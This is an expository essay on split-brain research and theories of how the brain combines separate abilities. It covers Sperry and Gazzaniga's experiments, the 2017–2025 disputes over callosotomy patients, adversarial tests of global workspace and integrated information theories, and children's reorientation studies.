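The corpus callosum is a bundle of more than 200 million nerve fibres that links the brain's left and right hemispheres. Since about 1940 surgeons have sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. The operation separates abilities that a person normally uses together, which lets psychologists study what joins them.

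Once they recover from the operation, most split-brain patients can get through a conversation or even a routine medical examination without anyone noticing the split, as Roger Sperry (1981) reported in his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*. Patients also say that they feel unchanged, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about what the operation does to the mind. Feeling like one self is therefore poor evidence of how well one's abilities are connected.

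### The standard test

A split-brain patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and an experimenter flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for her to move her eyes. Each hemisphere receives only what appears on the opposite side of the dot and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. If the picture is on the right, she names it. If it is on the left, she typically says she saw nothing, but her left hand can still point to a matching object.

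In *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, Sperry (1977) concluded that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium". Earlier experiments on monkeys had suggested the same. Polarising filters showed each hemisphere something different in the same place, so that one hemisphere learned to choose circles and avoid crosses while the other learned the reverse, from the same series of choices. Human patients sometimes shook their heads or looked annoyed when they gave a wrong answer aloud, apparently because the silent right hemisphere knew the correct answer. In later tests, the right hemisphere could also pick out the patient's own photograph.

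Some things still crossed between the hemispheres. The feeling a picture aroused in the right soon affected the left, probably through the brain stem, and could help the patient guess aloud what the picture was.

Specific ideas mostly did not cross between the hemispheres. Michael Gazzaniga, who began this research with Sperry, describes a misleading case in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and a colleague flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. But when they tried "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper rather than a tall building. Each hemisphere had added its own word to the drawing, and the brain had not combined the two. When they flashed both "fire" and "arm" to the right hemisphere, the left hand drew a rifle. One hemisphere could combine two words by itself, so the cut had not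 removed the ability to combine ideas.

### The interpreter

In their best-known experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He chose a chicken from a set of cards with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why he chose the shovel, he said at once that you need one to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere had to produce the answer but had no information about the snow.

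Gazzaniga calls the process that produces such explanations the interpreter, and places it in the left hemisphere. Healthy people also invent reasons, as the choice-blindness experiments found, but here the experimenters knew the real cause and knew that information about it could not easily have reached the part of the brain that speaks. This patient had lost the pathway from a mental process to speech and still answered fluently when asked about that process, which weakens the objection that people without such a pathway would say nothing.

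Gazzaniga suggests that the interpreter also makes a brain of many specialised modules feel like one mind. That may explain the feeling, but not how the modules work together. The right hemisphere matched the shovel to the snow without the interpreter's help, and in Sperry's tests it recognised the patient's face without being able to say so.

### Patients who can answer with either hand

*Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the textbook account with a study of two patients. It confirmed that they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they always knew when something had appeared, and did much better than chance at reporting where it was, which way it was tilted and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even when they felt sure of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded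 that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

Gazzaniga and three colleagues replied in *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) that information could have crossed between the hemispheres in other ways. One is cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other detects. An earlier patient, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took steadily longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Another possibility is that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, which would be enough for pointing. A third is that connections in the midbrain, which surgeons leave intact, carry rough information about location.

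The two sides describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that the location of a picture crossed between the hemispheres but its identity did not, whereas Pinto and colleagues report that patients recognised identity well above chance with every kind of response. Pinto's team also argues that cueing should take time, yet pointing with the "wrong" hand was no slower. Their critics answer that the patients had many years to practise, and that the study gave no reaction times for spoken answers.

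Cueing would undermine the claim that these patients have one consciousness, but it would still be a way of joining abilities. L.B. found the word for a number he could not name by counting, a skill he had learned for other purposes. If a habit can partly replace 200 million nerve fibres, a theory of how abilities combine has to allow for learned methods.

### One centimetre of fibres

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with one, called BT, who still had about a centimetre at the back. Textbooks assign that part mainly to vision, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on his left and right but not what he felt with his two hands.

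In one test, they touched a finger on one hand of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the matching finger on the other hand:

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT also named objects in his left hand, and he could follow spoken instructions and copy patterns of blocks with either hand. TJ could point to where she had been touched on her left hand, but when she held an object in it, she insisted that she felt nothing. When her right hand failed to arrange some blocks, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

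In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), a companion study of brain scans, Santander and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres was still coordinated when only a small part of the corpus callosum remained. Sperry had similarly reported in 1977 that, in animals, a one-centimetre strand was enough to combine what the two hemispheres perceived.

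The result suggests that a small channel can carry many kinds of information. If each pair of abilities needed its own fibres, BT should have lost most of the combinations. But he is one patient, and the researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganised. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant did lose particular combinations when researchers tested them within a few months of surgery.

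Bekir and colleagues also present their results as evidence against Pinto's claim that patients can respond equally well with either hand. The comparison isn't exact, because their visual test asked patients how many fingers someone was holding up, while Pinto's asked where something had appeared. Their fully split patients had also had surgery less than three years earlier, whereas Pinto's had lived with a split brain for decades, so practice could explain much of the difference. The university's announcement, Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, goes further and says that a few fibres can "unify consciousness", but the bedside tests measured only whether information crossed between the hemispheres.

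### One mind, two minds or no whole number

Philosophers and scientists have drawn at least four conclusions about how many minds a split-brain patient has. Sperry concluded that the answer is two, and the best evidence for this is that the hemispheres can do different things at once. In one experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display spanned both sides of the visual field, while healthy people were no faster.

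Pinto argues that a split-brain patient has one mind, which perceives the world in two unconnected streams. Similarly, someone watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync still has one mind, even though she has trouble matching voices to faces.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test of whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. The patient would choose freely among four options and show her choice only by imagining something, such as a particular movement, while a scanner recorded each hemisphere separately. If two minds chose independently and had no favourites, the hemispheres would agree about 5 times in 20, whereas with one mind they should agree nearly every time. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence against one mind. Constant agreement would be weaker evidence against two, because hemispheres with the same upbringing may have the same favourites, and leftover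 connections could carry a choice from one to the other.

Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits split-brain patients. It is hard to see why patients with one mind couldn't compare two pictures in front of them, or why patients with two would behave so normally outside the laboratory. He suspected that the unity of an ordinary mind is also a matter of degree. His view would lose its support if choices, memories and plans turned out to be either all shared or all separate on every measure, but so far the measures disagree.

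Elizabeth Schechter, who co-wrote the review, argues that a split-brain patient has two thinkers but is one person. Each hemisphere has its own experiences and intentions, but neither regards the other as somebody else, and both use the idea of "I" for the whole human being. Constant agreement between the hemispheres in the scanner would count against her claim that there are two thinkers. Her claim that there is one person would be weakened if one hemisphere treated the other as a separate individual, for example by bargaining with it or resenting it.

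In one experiment, researchers flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he reached the answer. His hemispheres may have been cooperating like two thinkers, or he may have known the digit all along and needed help only to find the word. De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence can't yet settle how many conscious agents there are. It is clearer about abilities, since a patient's hemispheres can share some information without sharing all of it, however many minds there are.

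### The global workspace

Even within one hemisphere, something has to bring the right information together. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a global workspace. Many specialised processes run unconsciously at the same time and compete for access to it. The workspace broadcasts the winning process's information to all the others, and on this theory the broadcast makes the information conscious. When the walker in the hills remembers her promise, the memory becomes available at once to the systems that plan her route, move her legs and produce her speech.

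A workspace saves a lot of wiring. Direct one-way links between every pair of n systems would number

n × (n − 1)

whereas a workspace needs only 2n, one into it and one out of it for each system. For 50 systems that is 100 links and not 2,450. A new ability could also work with all the old ones as soon as it had its two links. If the brain works this way, one fairly simple principle does much of the joining.

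The theory also partly answers Fodor's question of how a mind finds the relevant facts. Once the workspace has broadcast "the milk is sour", every specialised process can check at the same time whether it holds anything relevant, so nothing has to search through them one by one. If several respond, the strongest signal is supposed to win, but the theory doesn't explain why the signal about the stopped lift should be stronger than one about the price of milk.

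Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a version of global workspace theory in which the workspace depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Its main rival in recent experiments has been integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with how much a network affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Supporters of that theory expect to find the crucial network mostly at the back of the cortex. Both theories seem to imply that a fully split brain has two conscious minds, because far more information flows within each hemisphere than between the two.

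*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that supporters of both theories agreed on in advance and neutral researchers carried out. The researchers used scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes and watched for a few particular targets. Each image appeared for between half a second and one and a half seconds.

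The researchers tested three predictions:

- **Where the brain represents what a person sees.** From activity at the back of the cortex, a computer could tell faces from objects and also tell which way a face was turned. From the prefrontal cortex, it could tell faces from objects but mostly not their direction. This was awkward for the workspace theory, since people saw the direction too.
- **How long the activity lasts.** The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when it appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicted, though the brain did not keep up information about direction in this way.
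- **Which areas work in step.** Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back, and the researchers did not find it. The planned analysis did not find the link to the prefrontal cortex that the workspace theory predicted either, although a later exploratory analysis found a brief one.

Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how researchers measure consciousness, judges that neither theory's central prediction survived intact. Both sides can still keep their main idea and change their view of where in the brain it applies. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests in monkeys and mice.

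The experiment is less informative about how abilities are joined, because participants only had to recognise one picture at a time and the direction of a face never mattered to their task. Such details might enter a workspace only when a person needs them for a decision. If so, the workspace theory would still fail as an account of everything people consciously see, but it could be right about how a memory comes to affect a plan. A better test would make people combine two kinds of information that they could otherwise use separately.

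### A toy in the corner of a room

Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke ran such a test with young children in the 1990s. A child watched an adult hide a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room, then turned around with her eyes covered until she lost her bearings. Three walls were white and one short wall was blue. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, such as those with a long wall on the left. The blue wall narrows it to the two corners at its ends, so only one corner fits both clues.

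Young children searched the two corners that fitted the shape about equally often, as if the blue wall weren't there. Adults commonly use both clues, and the review *A new biomarker to examine the role of hippocampal function* puts the change at about age six. Children learn to use "left" and "right" correctly at around the same age. Spelke therefore suggested that language joins the two kinds of information, because a phrase like "left of the blue wall" can contain both a direction and a colour.

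In 1999 she, Linda Hermer-Vazquez and Alla Katsnelson tested this on adults. Those who repeated a recorded speech aloud during the task searched like small children, but those who clapped along to a rhythm still used the blue wall. If language were the general means of joining abilities, it would be a single mechanism, and people might be able to describe it.

Later results weakened the case. *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties* reports that young children used the coloured wall in a room of 8 by 12 feet but not in one of 4 by 6.25 feet. The children's language was no better in the larger room, but a distant wall may be a more useful landmark. Fish can also learn to combine the shape of a tank with a blue wall. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults could use the wall while repeating speech if they had clear instructions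 or a larger room. A spatial task that needed no speech interfered at least as much as repeating speech did.

Language may still help by directing a child's attention to a clue they would have ignored, or by making the clue easier to remember. But fish can combine these clues without language, and doing so may not require a separate joining mechanism either. Suppose the system that tracks shape adds one point to each of the two corners that fit the room's shape, and the system that recognises the wall adds one point to each of the two that fit the wall's position. The right corner gets two points, two others get one each, and the last gets none. An animal that goes to the corner with the most points has combined its abilities by addition. Small children might fail in a small room only because the blue wall adds too little to the score.

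Adding votes works when both systems are choosing among the same few corners, but the walker's map and her promise don't share a list of options. Before she can weigh them, she has to see that a path on the map affects whether she can make a phone call, and no experiment with corners shows how people do that.

### One joining mechanism, several or none

Cutting the corpus callosum disrupts many combinations of abilities at once and leaves the separate abilities intact. Damage to a single joining mechanism should have the same effect, but the corpus callosum is more like a cable that carries many kinds of information between the hemispheres. After the cut, each hemisphere can still combine the information it has, so whatever does the combining exists on both sides.

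The routes between the hemispheres also have different functions. In 1996 Elizabeth Franz and colleagues asked split-brain patients to draw a different shape with each hand at the same time. Healthy people find this hard because each hand distorts the other's drawing. The patients drew without this interference, but their hands still moved in time together. The corpus callosum evidently links the plans for the shapes, and something else links the timing. Sperry found that emotion can also cross between the hemispheres without the corpus callosum. These findings count against any theory in which one structure joins all the abilities.

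Damage to the frontal lobes is better evidence for a specialised mechanism. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with this damage who did well on intelligence tests but could not manage a simple list of errands. They could do each errand on its own, but they broke rules, forgot what they had set out to do, or failed to switch tasks in time. They probably could not have made the walker's decision to turn back. They could still recognise objects, hold a conversation and use both hands together, so this mechanism keeps track of several goals but doesn't join all of a person's abilities.

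The evidence therefore favours several joining mechanisms over one, and suggests that some combinations need no mechanism beyond the abilities themselves. It doesn't show that the mechanisms follow different principles. If the cortex runs one learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes, every part of it might combine its inputs by the same rule. Different injuries would still disrupt different combinations, because each would cut different inputs. Studies of damage can find a place where abilities meet, but they can't isolate a rule that applies everywhere, because no injury to a single place would remove it.
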